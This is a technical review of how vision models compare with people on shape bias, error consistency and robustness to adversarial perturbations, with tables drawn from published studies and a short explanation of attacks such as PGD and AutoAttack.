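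When people named either of the two objects in a hybrid image, they chose the one that matched its shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figure was 17.2 percent for VGG-16, 22.1 for ResNet-50, 31.2 for GoogLeNet and 42.9 for AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks. Earlier in the same study, the networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but that might have been because they had not been trained on such pictures. The hybrids look more like ordinary photographs, which makes that explanation less likely.

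Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet caused the preference for texture, since small local patterns are enough to classify much of it. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ImageNet images. The researchers repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81 percent of the time. Because the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come from the training data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the new network was 60.2 percent accurate, compared with 76.1 percent for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images.

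### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation excludes any other answer. Researchers also exclude the 80 hybrids whose shape and texture come from the same category, leaving 1,200. The first two rows below are counts converted from the ResNet-50 percentages in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019). The other three rows are invented.

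| Model | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 140 | 581 | 479 | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50, altered training images | 460 | 280 | 460 | 62.2% |
| Invented model A | 960 | 240 | 0 | 80% |
| Invented model B | 96 | 24 | 1,080 | 80% |
| Invented model C | 48 | 2 | 1,150 | 96% |

Model C matches the human score while giving a meaningless answer to 1,150 of the 1,200 pictures. Models A and B have the same shape bias, although A recognises ten times as many shapes and ten times as many textures as B. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same proportions in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* to argue that the ratio does not show how well a model can use either cue.

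Discarded answers also affect the scores of real networks, which are less extreme than model C. When Hermann and colleagues applied an edge-detecting filter to half of the training images, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 24.8 percent. The share of hybrids it classified by shape rose only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent, while the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4 to 38.9 percent. Most of the increase in shape bias therefore came from the network getting worse at textures.

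Measured shape bias also depends on which labels a model is allowed to use. An ImageNet classifier normally chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test counts only 16 categories. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks using all their labels picked the correct shape for 4 percent of hybrids and the correct texture for 21 percent. With only the preselected categories allowed, these figures rose to 20 and 30 percent. Based on these averages, the same networks had a shape bias of 16 percent with all labels and 40 percent with the restricted set, on the same pictures.

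### Scale, architecture and training

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* puts most vision models at 20 to 30 percent shape bias and people at 96 percent. ViT-22B's developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet at three image resolutions, and the 384-pixel version reached a record 87 percent. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 percent for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a much smaller model trained like CLIP on two billion web images. The two models also had different training data, and ViT-H-14 was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the 27-point gap does not isolate the effect of size.

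Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested several models that differ in fewer ways:

| What changes | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| More layers: ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Broader data: ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to ResNet-50 trained as CLIP | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| Architecture and size: CLIP ResNet-50 to CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.8% | 60.2% |
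| Size and resolution: EVA-CLIP with 5 billion parameters to 8 billion | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning on ImageNet: CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 59.8% | 32.1% |

Training on CLIP's 400 million captioned images did not increase a ResNet-50's shape bias. The same training gave a vision transformer a shape bias of 60 percent. That transformer is also larger, but size probably explains little of the difference, since CLIP's ResNet-101 scored only 25.4 percent. Among the EVA-CLIP models, which other researchers trained with a similar method, the larger one scored lower, but it also used 448-pixel images, so the resolution may have caused the drop.

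Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet switched almost a quarter of all its answers from shape to texture. Discarded answers cannot explain this change, because the model named one of the two cues on 84 percent of hybrids before fine-tuning and on 83 percent afterwards. ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87 percent after fine-tuning on the same dataset, so fine-tuning on ImageNet does not always produce a preference for texture.

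Gavrikov and colleagues focused on vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. When they asked these models to pick one of the 16 categories, most scored between 53 and 74 percent. The size of the language model did not predict the score. LLaVA-NeXT scored 59.2 percent with 7 billion parameters, 57.2 with 13 billion and 56.0 with 34 billion, but the larger version of the older LLaVA v1.5 scored higher than the smaller one (64.1 percent compared with 61.4).

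Even this result depends on which answers are counted. The researchers also asked for short captions, many of which were too vague to name any category. After they removed the vague captions, larger models mostly did score higher, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT rose from 66.2 to 73.6 percent. But 59 percent of that model's captions were vague, so the higher score is based on a minority of the pictures.

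Changing the prompt alone can change a model's score. With different prompts, InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49 to 72 percent, while the number of hybrids on which it named either object hardly changed. Another language model had searched for the most effective prompts using the same test pictures, so the range might be narrower on new pictures. Instructions also affect people's answers, but only to a limited extent. In the original study, people told to identify the texture and ignore the shape still chose the shape about 70 percent of the time.

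Augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random, can have a larger effect than any of these. Standard training crops each image to a random region, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and a crop that small often cuts off the object's outline. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 62.2 percent without changing its architecture or the source of its training images. They found that changing the training objective or the architecture had smaller effects and never produced a model that chose shape most of the time. Other researchers have raised shape bias with adversarial training or by blurring the test images.

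A high shape bias therefore does not require a large model. ViT-22B's size may have contributed to its record, but the comparisons that come closest to isolating size show small or inconsistent effects.

### Preferring a cue and depending on it

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate a cat. A model that prefers texture when the two conflict may still need shape to recognise the photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that cue conflict measures only the preference, and that the original test measured it unfairly. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image. The transferred style also includes colour and pieces of contour. The human participants responded using silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

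They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each observer kept.

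| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training cut the sensitivity to disrupted local shape by about half without making the network larger. CLIP's transformer came closest to people, and it has the same number of parameters as the other transformer in the table.

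The same figures support a weaker version of the original finding. When texture was reduced, ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent of its accuracy and people lost about 2 percent, so the network still depended on texture much more than people did. The dispute is also partly about definitions. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would seem to follow texture in the original study, where the bottle texture was a crowd of bottles, but local shape in the shuffling experiment.

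Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the comparison was uneven. Shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a car than gentle smoothing does, and then any observer would lose more accuracy from shuffling. To put the two kinds of damage on one scale, they described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the categories:

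J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which bends shapes. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blurring, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture.

This reply is inconclusive because Jiang and colleagues changed both the alterations and the scale. Blurring softens edges as well as surfaces. By one of their measures, a typical blurred image kept only 57 percent of the original's edge structure, so some of the lost accuracy may come from lost local shape. The vision transformers they tested generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both alterations. These models appear to have become less dependent on any single cue, which is different from switching from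 texture to shape.

Kim and colleagues question the hybrids themselves. When they asked 88 people to identify the cues, agreement beyond chance (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for the shapes in the original hybrids and only 0.29 for the textures. A preference for shape means little if the texture is unrecognisable. Gavrikov and colleagues found that all 19 vision-language models missed both cues on only 6 of the 1,200 hybrids, which is some evidence that the images are usable. But a hybrid with only one clear cue can pass that test, and both cues must be clear for the conflict to be fair.

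Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images that each isolate one cue. Ten categories, such as hourglass, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry, test texture. A model scores higher the higher it ranks the correct label among all its labels, and shape and texture are scored separately. On this test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got 49 percent of its combined score from texture, compared with 77 percent on the original hybrids. However, the new images contain no conflict between cues, and the shape and texture scores come from different objects. The test measures how well a model recognises each kind of cue, so it cannot replace a measure of which cue the model follows when the two conflict.

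The separate scores show more clearly what improves in large pretrained models. Among versions of OpenCLIP and of DINOv2, a family trained on images without captions, those with higher ImageNet accuracy recognised both shapes and textures better. A ratio doesn't show this improvement, because it stays the same when both scores rise in proportion.

When a model's shape bias rises, shape determines a larger share of its answers on images where shape and texture conflict, counting only answers that match one of the two. The underlying counts also show whether the model recognised more shapes or only fewer textures. A higher shape bias does not show that the model depends on shape in ordinary photographs, or that it will do correspondingly better on unfamiliar ones. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, distorting the colours of training images raised shape bias by 6 points and accuracy on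 ImageNet-Sketch from 22.4 to 28.1 percent. The remaining changes raised shape bias by another 36 points but sketch accuracy by only 2.4, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by almost 6. ViT-22B's shape bias of 87 percent is good evidence that it classifies these conflicting images much as people do, but a model and a person can both label a cat with elephant skin as a cat and still misclassify different photographs.

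## Whether models make the same mistakes as people

Two observers who each recognise 80 percent of a set of pictures may get the same pictures wrong or completely different ones. If scale makes models see more as people do, larger models should make more of their mistakes on pictures that people also get wrong. Researchers test this with error consistency, a statistic that compares mistakes image by image. Some large models score higher on it than older ones, but the score also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between weak and strong models.

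### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency as a way to compare networks with people. Both observers classify the same images, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers agree on most images by chance, so the measure corrects for this with a formula known as Cohen's κ (kappa):

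chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. κ is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose two observers each get 95 percent of 1,000 images right, and their errors are independent. On average they are both right on 902.5 images and both wrong on 2.5, so they agree on 90.5 percent of the images, and κ is 0. If 25 of each observer's 50 errors are on the same images, agreement rises only to 95 percent, but κ rises to 0.47. If they share no errors, they still agree on 90 percent of the images, and κ is −0.05.

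Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ more concretely. Suppose one observer copies another's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and responds independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. On the main benchmark, κ between people averages about 0.43, as if each had copied 43 percent of another person's results. Models are usually compared with this human–human ceiling, since people themselves fall well short of a κ of 1.

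κ does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If one observer calls a bear a dog and another calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also point out that a high κ is necessary for two observers to be using the same strategy, but does not prove that they are.

### How accuracy limits the score

Two observers with different accuracies cannot make all the same errors. Suppose a person gets 72 of 100 images right and a model gets 90 right. Even if the person also misses all 10 images the model misses, the two disagree on the other 18 that the person misses. Observed agreement is then 82 percent and chance agreement is 67.6 percent, which gives a κ of 0.44. This is the highest κ that a model with 90 percent accuracy can reach with this person.

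If p is the higher accuracy and q the lower, the limit is:

highest possible κ = 2q(1 − p) / (p + q − 2pq)

For a person who is 72 percent accurate, this gives:

| Model accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

A perfect model agrees with a person on exactly the images the person gets right. The agreement expected by chance is the same, so κ is 0. As any model nears perfect accuracy, its κ with people must therefore fall towards zero, and this fall is not evidence that the model recognises things in a less human way. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time, which makes κ easier to interpret across models of different accuracy.

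The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and models on the main benchmark. Benchmark scores are more precise than this because they average over many conditions. Even so, when Klein and colleagues reanalysed published results, many of the differences between models were not statistically significant, though the gap between models and people remained.

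### The benchmark of 2021

In an early study, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared the errors of sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with those of people on silhouettes, edge drawings and the shape–texture hybrids. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. Their agreement with people was close to chance on the edge drawings and hybrids. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

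In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to the 17 test sets described earlier. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose one of 16 categories. The researchers kept exposures short because most networks process an image in a single pass, whereas a person with more time can reconsider. People might therefore be more accurate than these results show if they had longer to look. Several people saw the same images, which is necessary for calculating κ.

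The training sets for the 52 models ranged from about 1 million to about 1 billion images. People averaged 72 percent across the benchmark. ResNet-50 scored 56 percent, CLIP scored 71 percent, and a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images scored 73 percent. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, scored 83 percent.

The models ranked differently on error consistency. CLIP scored highest at 0.28, while ResNet-50 scored 0.21 and Noisy Student 0.17. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, but after correcting for chance, it shared fewer errors with people than ResNet-50, a standard network that was 27 points less accurate.

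The comparisons use distorted and stylised images because people and networks make few errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where both were about 96 percent accurate in the 2020 study. As a result, the evidence for human-like errors comes from a different kind of image than the evidence for robustness on unfamiliar photographs.

The 17 sets also split into two groups. On five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, hybrids and blurred images), people were more robust than models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On the other twelve, where the best models beat people, more accurate models were no more consistent with people. The limit on κ probably explains part of this split, because a model's highest possible κ rises as its accuracy approaches that of people and falls once it passes them. The limit cannot explain all of the split, because it can rise without the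 model sharing more of people's errors.

### Size and data in the same study

To test for an effect of training data, Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to all 52 models. Those trained on more than standard ImageNet had significantly higher κ, and transformers had somewhat higher κ than convolutional networks. The regression did not include model size, but their published scores allow some closer comparisons:

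| What changes | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Size: ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 | 52.1 → 58.4% | 0.201 → 0.190 |
| Size: small to large vision transformer | 57.9 → 70.6% | 0.216 → 0.222 |
| Size: ResNet-50 trained without labels, made four times as wide | 59.6 → 67.7% | 0.179 → 0.179 |
| Data: ResNet-101, 1 million to 14 million images | 58.3 → 67.2% | 0.192 → 0.252 |
| Data: ResNet-50, 1 million to 940 million images | 55.9 → 67.7% | 0.208 → 0.211 |
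| Data: large vision transformer, 1 million to 14 million images | 70.6 → 73.3% | 0.222 → 0.206 |

Enlarging the model raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points in the first three rows but hardly changed κ. Adding data clearly helped the ResNet-101, made almost no difference to the ResNet-50 and slightly lowered the transformer's score. The models trained on more data also differed in how they were trained, and the smallest differences could be noise. Still, the average benefit of data in the regression seems to come much more from some kinds of model than from others.

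Some gains were also larger than the averages show. On sketches, CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images made errors more consistent with people's than with those of standard models, which no earlier model had done. To find out why CLIP did so well, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but this network was no more robust than a normally trained ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method also did poorly. They concluded that neither the labels nor the training objective alone explained CLIP's results, and that its objective and transformer architecture worked well together.

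Most models kept making the same errors as one another, and the training data seem to be the main reason. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older and quite different network, had a κ of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s had a κ of only 0.10 when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version of it. For sketches, the figures were 0.74 and 0.44, but for silhouettes they were nearly equal. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, patterns that happen to predict the label in those images. That would help explain why enlarging a model without changing its data barely affects which images it gets wrong.

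### What blurring the image does

The next records came from much larger models. Of the three versions of ViT-22B tested on the benchmark, the one that used 560-pixel images had the highest κ of any model up to then. Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text and that researchers had adapted for classification, then set a new record of 0.31. ViT-22B's best version therefore scored between CLIP's 0.28 and Imagen's 0.31, a gain of at most 0.03 over CLIP. The CLIP model in the 2021 study was a B/32, the smallest size in the earlier table of transformers, so the increase to 22 billion parameters raised κ very little.

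Some researchers thought Imagen's score might be explained by its training to generate images rather than its size. A model that generates images has to represent what whole objects look like, which might make its errors more human. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. They shrank or blurred test images before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which does not generate images, and left the model's parameters unchanged.

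| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B, 384-pixel version | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Just shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's, so generative training is not needed to explain Imagen's score. Blurring the images worked slightly better. It halved the gap that Imagen had left between models and people, from 0.12 to 0.06, and closed 60 percent of OpenCLIP's original gap. With blurred images, OpenCLIP also matched people in shape bias and average accuracy.

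Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect to the optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing, which weaken fine detail, especially during a brief glimpse. They calculated how much detail people can detect in 200 milliseconds and found that it matched the blur that gave the highest κ. Filtering the images directly with this human sensitivity curve gave a κ of 0.365. They also searched for the best filter without assuming it would be a blur, and found one that kept mainly coarse detail and scored 0.38, though they fitted and tested it on the same images.

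Part of the improvement could come from the model becoming less accurate. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 78 percent to the human level, and other OpenCLIP models also tended to reach their highest κ where their accuracy matched people's. Judging by the averages, the limit on κ had not kept OpenCLIP's κ low, since a model with 78 percent accuracy could score up to 0.84 with a person at 72 percent. But the benchmark calculates κ separately for each distortion and strength, and the gap in accuracy can be much larger in some of those conditions. Losing accuracy is not enough on its own to raise κ, because when Wolff and colleagues removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy fell sharply and κ was low.

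This makes it hard to attribute a model's score to scale. Blurring the images raised κ by 0.09, about three times the difference between CLIP and Imagen, without adding parameters, data or training. When large and small models use different image resolutions, the difference in their scores may therefore be due to resolution. Scale still matters, because blurring helped the web-trained OpenCLIP models more than most others, so what a model has learned makes a difference even when its input is human-like. But the gain came from removing detail that the model could use and people could not. A model that keeps using such detail will be more accurate than people and make different errors.

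Shape bias is also a poor predictor of whether a model gets the same images wrong as people do. ViT-22B classified images by shape rather than texture far more often than the unblurred OpenCLIP did, but its κ was slightly lower.

### Mild and severe distortion

The benchmark score averages over easy and hard images, and this can hide large changes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 test sets with 31 models. They argue that the strength settings of different distortions have no common meaning, since a given step in blur may be much harder for people than the same step in contrast. They instead ranked every condition by how far it lowered human accuracy:

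difficulty = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / spread on undistorted images

The spread is the standard deviation of people's log-odds accuracy on undistorted images. A more negative value means a harder condition. A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups: nearly normal, mildly distorted, severely distorted, and so distorted that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group when ranking the models, because errors made by guessing don't reveal how anyone sees.

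Alongside κ, they used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong label, beyond chance, on images that both get wrong. The two measures can differ widely. When contrast was very low, people strongly agreed on which images they could recognise, but rarely gave the same wrong answer for the others.

Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the severity of the distortion. They scored each model by its agreement with people as a fraction of people's agreement with one another, averaging the two measures. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, were more human-like than vision transformers trained without captions. Under severe distortion, the vision transformers caught up with the caption-trained models, and the convolutional networks fell behind both. With strong blur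 or noise, the convolutional networks' κ was close to zero.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the types of model rely on different visual features. Differences in accuracy may also explain part of it. Vision transformers were often the most accurate models on nearly normal images, where models usually beat people, and being more accurate than people lowers the highest possible κ. Under severe distortion, a network that fails on almost every image also has a lower maximum κ, because it is less accurate than people. Misclassification agreement is less affected by these differences because it counts only images that both observers get wrong, but the combined ranking includes both measures.

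The caption-trained models did well at both levels of difficulty. Most of the others had trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison cannot show whether the advantage came from captions or from broader data. No model came close to the human ceiling overall. One person's errors on distorted images predicted another person's errors better than they predicted a model's.

### Silhouettes and commercial models

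*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the benchmark's silhouettes, which ten people had already classified. The models included 23 large commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that accept both text and images, a type Xu and colleagues did not test. The people averaged 71.9 percent accuracy and a κ of 0.489 with one another.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Only four of these reached the human ceiling for κ: Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.59, GPT-5.4 at 0.54, GPT-5.5 at 0.51 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 0.49. The median κ of the other thirty was 78 percent of the ceiling. Even the highest model score is within the human range, since the most typical of the ten people scored 0.62 against the other nine.

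These figures are uncertain because they come from only 80 images. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human ceiling, so Athreya and Malladi describe it as level with people, not above them. The highest of 45 noisy scores is also likely to be a little too high. Still, this is a real change from 2020, when standard networks were less accurate than people on silhouettes and more consistent with each other than with people.

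It also does not conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that no model nears the ceiling, because silhouettes are a single test, and one of the five on which κ had risen with accuracy in 2021. Success on silhouettes also does not carry over to other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects, and compared their choices with people's. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the usual human choice 40 percent of the time, while always picking the first object would have matched it 39 percent of the time. The best model matched it 56 percent of the time, while people agreed with their own earlier choices 86 percent of the time.

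Athreya and Malladi conclude that human-like errors come from the training recipe and not from scale or accuracy. Their scores for models of different sizes within the same family give some reason to doubt the part about scale:

| Family, from smaller to larger | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, Mini, full | 69.6, 78.7, 78.5% | 0.29, 0.40, 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 81.8, 83.5, 83.8% | 0.32, 0.34, 0.37 |
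| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 75.0, 68.8, 82.5% | 0.43, 0.44, 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 and 7 billion parameters | 77.0, 82.3% | 0.33, 0.39 |
| SmolVLM, 256 million and 2 billion parameters | 43.0, 72.2% | 0.25, 0.30 |

In four of the five families, κ rises with every step up in size. Most of the steps are small enough to be noise. The companies also do not publish the sizes of GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, and the versions of each may differ in training as well as size. Still, the consistent direction suggests that larger models make mistakes more like people's, particularly for GPT-5, where κ rose from Mini to the full model with no gain in accuracy.

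Changes between releases were larger. Claude Opus's κ rose from 0.43 in version 4.5 to 0.59 in 4.6, then fell to 0.33 in 4.7, while its accuracy stayed between 77 and 83 percent. Some of this is probably noise too, but such a large drop in a newer model from the same line would be strange if κ depended mainly on size or general ability.

### Size, data or accuracy

Of the possible causes of more human-like errors, model size has the weakest evidence. In the 2021 scores, larger networks trained on the same images were more accurate but no more consistent with people, and ViT-22B was little more consistent with people than a far smaller CLIP model. Results from the commercial model families suggest that size may have a modest effect on silhouettes, which a test with many more images could confirm or rule out. The evidence for broader training data is stronger, since it raised κ on average in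 2021 and the caption-trained models held up best across levels of difficulty. But the benefit varies by architecture, and Noisy Student still made errors quite unlike people's after training on 300 million images.

κ varies most regularly with a model's accuracy relative to people. It tends to rise while models are catching up with people on a test, and it stops rising, or falls, once they are ahead. The claim that larger models make more human-like errors is therefore true over a limited range, and mostly for distorted images. It cannot be extended to ever larger models, because κ must eventually fall if a model keeps improving. To learn whether such models still resemble people, researchers would need images hard enough that both make many errors, or measures such as misclassification agreement that compare the wrong answers themselves.

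## Accuracy under deliberate perturbation as models grow

Vision models with ordinary training still fail under small adversarial perturbations. At the perturbation sizes usually tested, their accuracy is close to zero at every model size. This supports the claim that larger models remain easy to fool, but only weakly, because accuracy near zero can hide slow improvement. A clearer answer requires thorough attacks and a measurement of the smallest perturbation that fools each model.

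### How an attack searches

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack computes the gradient with respect to the image's colour values instead, and changes the image to raise the loss. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one small update:

new δ = clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ), −ε, ε )

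Each update moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping then limits each value's total change to the budget ε. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. It is weaker because the best direction at the original image may not be the best one further away.

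The same method works on CLIP's zero-shot classification. The attacker changes the image to raise the loss for the correct caption (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*).

### AutoAttack and gradient masking

An attack can only give an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because it may miss damaging perturbations. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 44.5 percent under FGSM, 38.7 percent under 100 steps of PGD and 34.1 percent under AutoAttack, a stronger test, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing the attack can also reverse a ranking. One robust ResNet-152 led a robust Wide-ResNet-50 by 3.6 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

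AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them. It has no settings to tune, so researchers cannot make a model look better by choosing a weak configuration. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, call it the de facto standard for vision models.

One of the four attacks uses only the model's outputs, which helps to expose gradient masking, where damaging perturbations exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. For example, if a program rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the model sees the image, a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing after rounding. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to find a perturbation. The model looks robust to PGD, but an attack that doesn't depend on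 that gradient can still fool it.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces images to a few colour levels before passing them to DINOv2, which then retrieves matching photographs of Oxford landmarks. With this defence, the largest version tested had a retrieval score of 88.58 percent on unaltered images and 88.85 percent under an attack called SIA. A worst-case score can't exceed the score on unaltered images, so SIA did not find the worst case. An attack designed around the dithering might lower the score a great deal. Xing and colleagues note that attackers have defeated earlier, similar defences that act only at test time by adapting to them.

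Gradient masking complicates the question of scale because gradients can change as models and datasets grow. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that gradients shrank as the training set grew, on three small image datasets. It argues that this was real robustness, since the classifiers had no special defence. But a classifier can also have tiny gradients because it is very confident, so small gradients alone do not show that it is robust. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the literature on model size as contradictory, and used an attack checked for known failures. It found that over-parameterised networks were more robust than smaller ones, even where extra parameters had stopped improving ordinary accuracy.

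### Three measures

Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model get image x wrong, with r(x) = 0 if the model already gets it wrong. Then:

accuracy at budget ε = share of images with r(x) > ε

Researchers can report accuracy at one fixed budget ε or the median of r, the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify a given image. The median is the budget at which the model gets half of the images wrong. Both summarize the distribution of r, but accuracy at ε depends only on the share of images with r above ε. This creates a floor problem, because if r is far below ε for almost every image, it could double without changing the reported accuracy.

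*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a model on each of 1,000 images, then plots accuracy at every perturbation budget. Earlier benchmarks disagreed, with one finding transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another finding no difference, and the paper attributes this to the choice of budget.

The third measure is transfer success, the share of images on which a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. It depends on both r and how similar the two models are. A high transfer rate is therefore good evidence that the target is vulnerable, but a low rate is poor evidence of robustness because the two models may just be dissimilar.

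### CLIP at the floor

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on both natural shifts and adversarial attacks. The table shows the four ResNet versions of CLIP, from smallest to largest. The middle columns give accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. "Iterative" covers three white-box attacks that take many steps, all of which gave the same result. The transfer attack is also iterative but was computed on a different model. The last column gives the median size of the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool, one of the iterative attacks, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

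| CLIP model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | FGSM | Iterative | Transfer | Median smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 5.9 | 0 | 52.3 | 0.0002 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3 | 44.2 | 8.6 | 0 | 54.8 | 0.0003 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 12.2 | 0 | 56.5 | 0.0003 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.7 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 0 | 61.8 | 0.0005 |

As these models grow along the same axis, they get better at natural distribution shift but stay easy to fool with adversarial perturbations. Their ObjectNet accuracy rises by 19 points, while their accuracy under the iterative attacks stays at zero.

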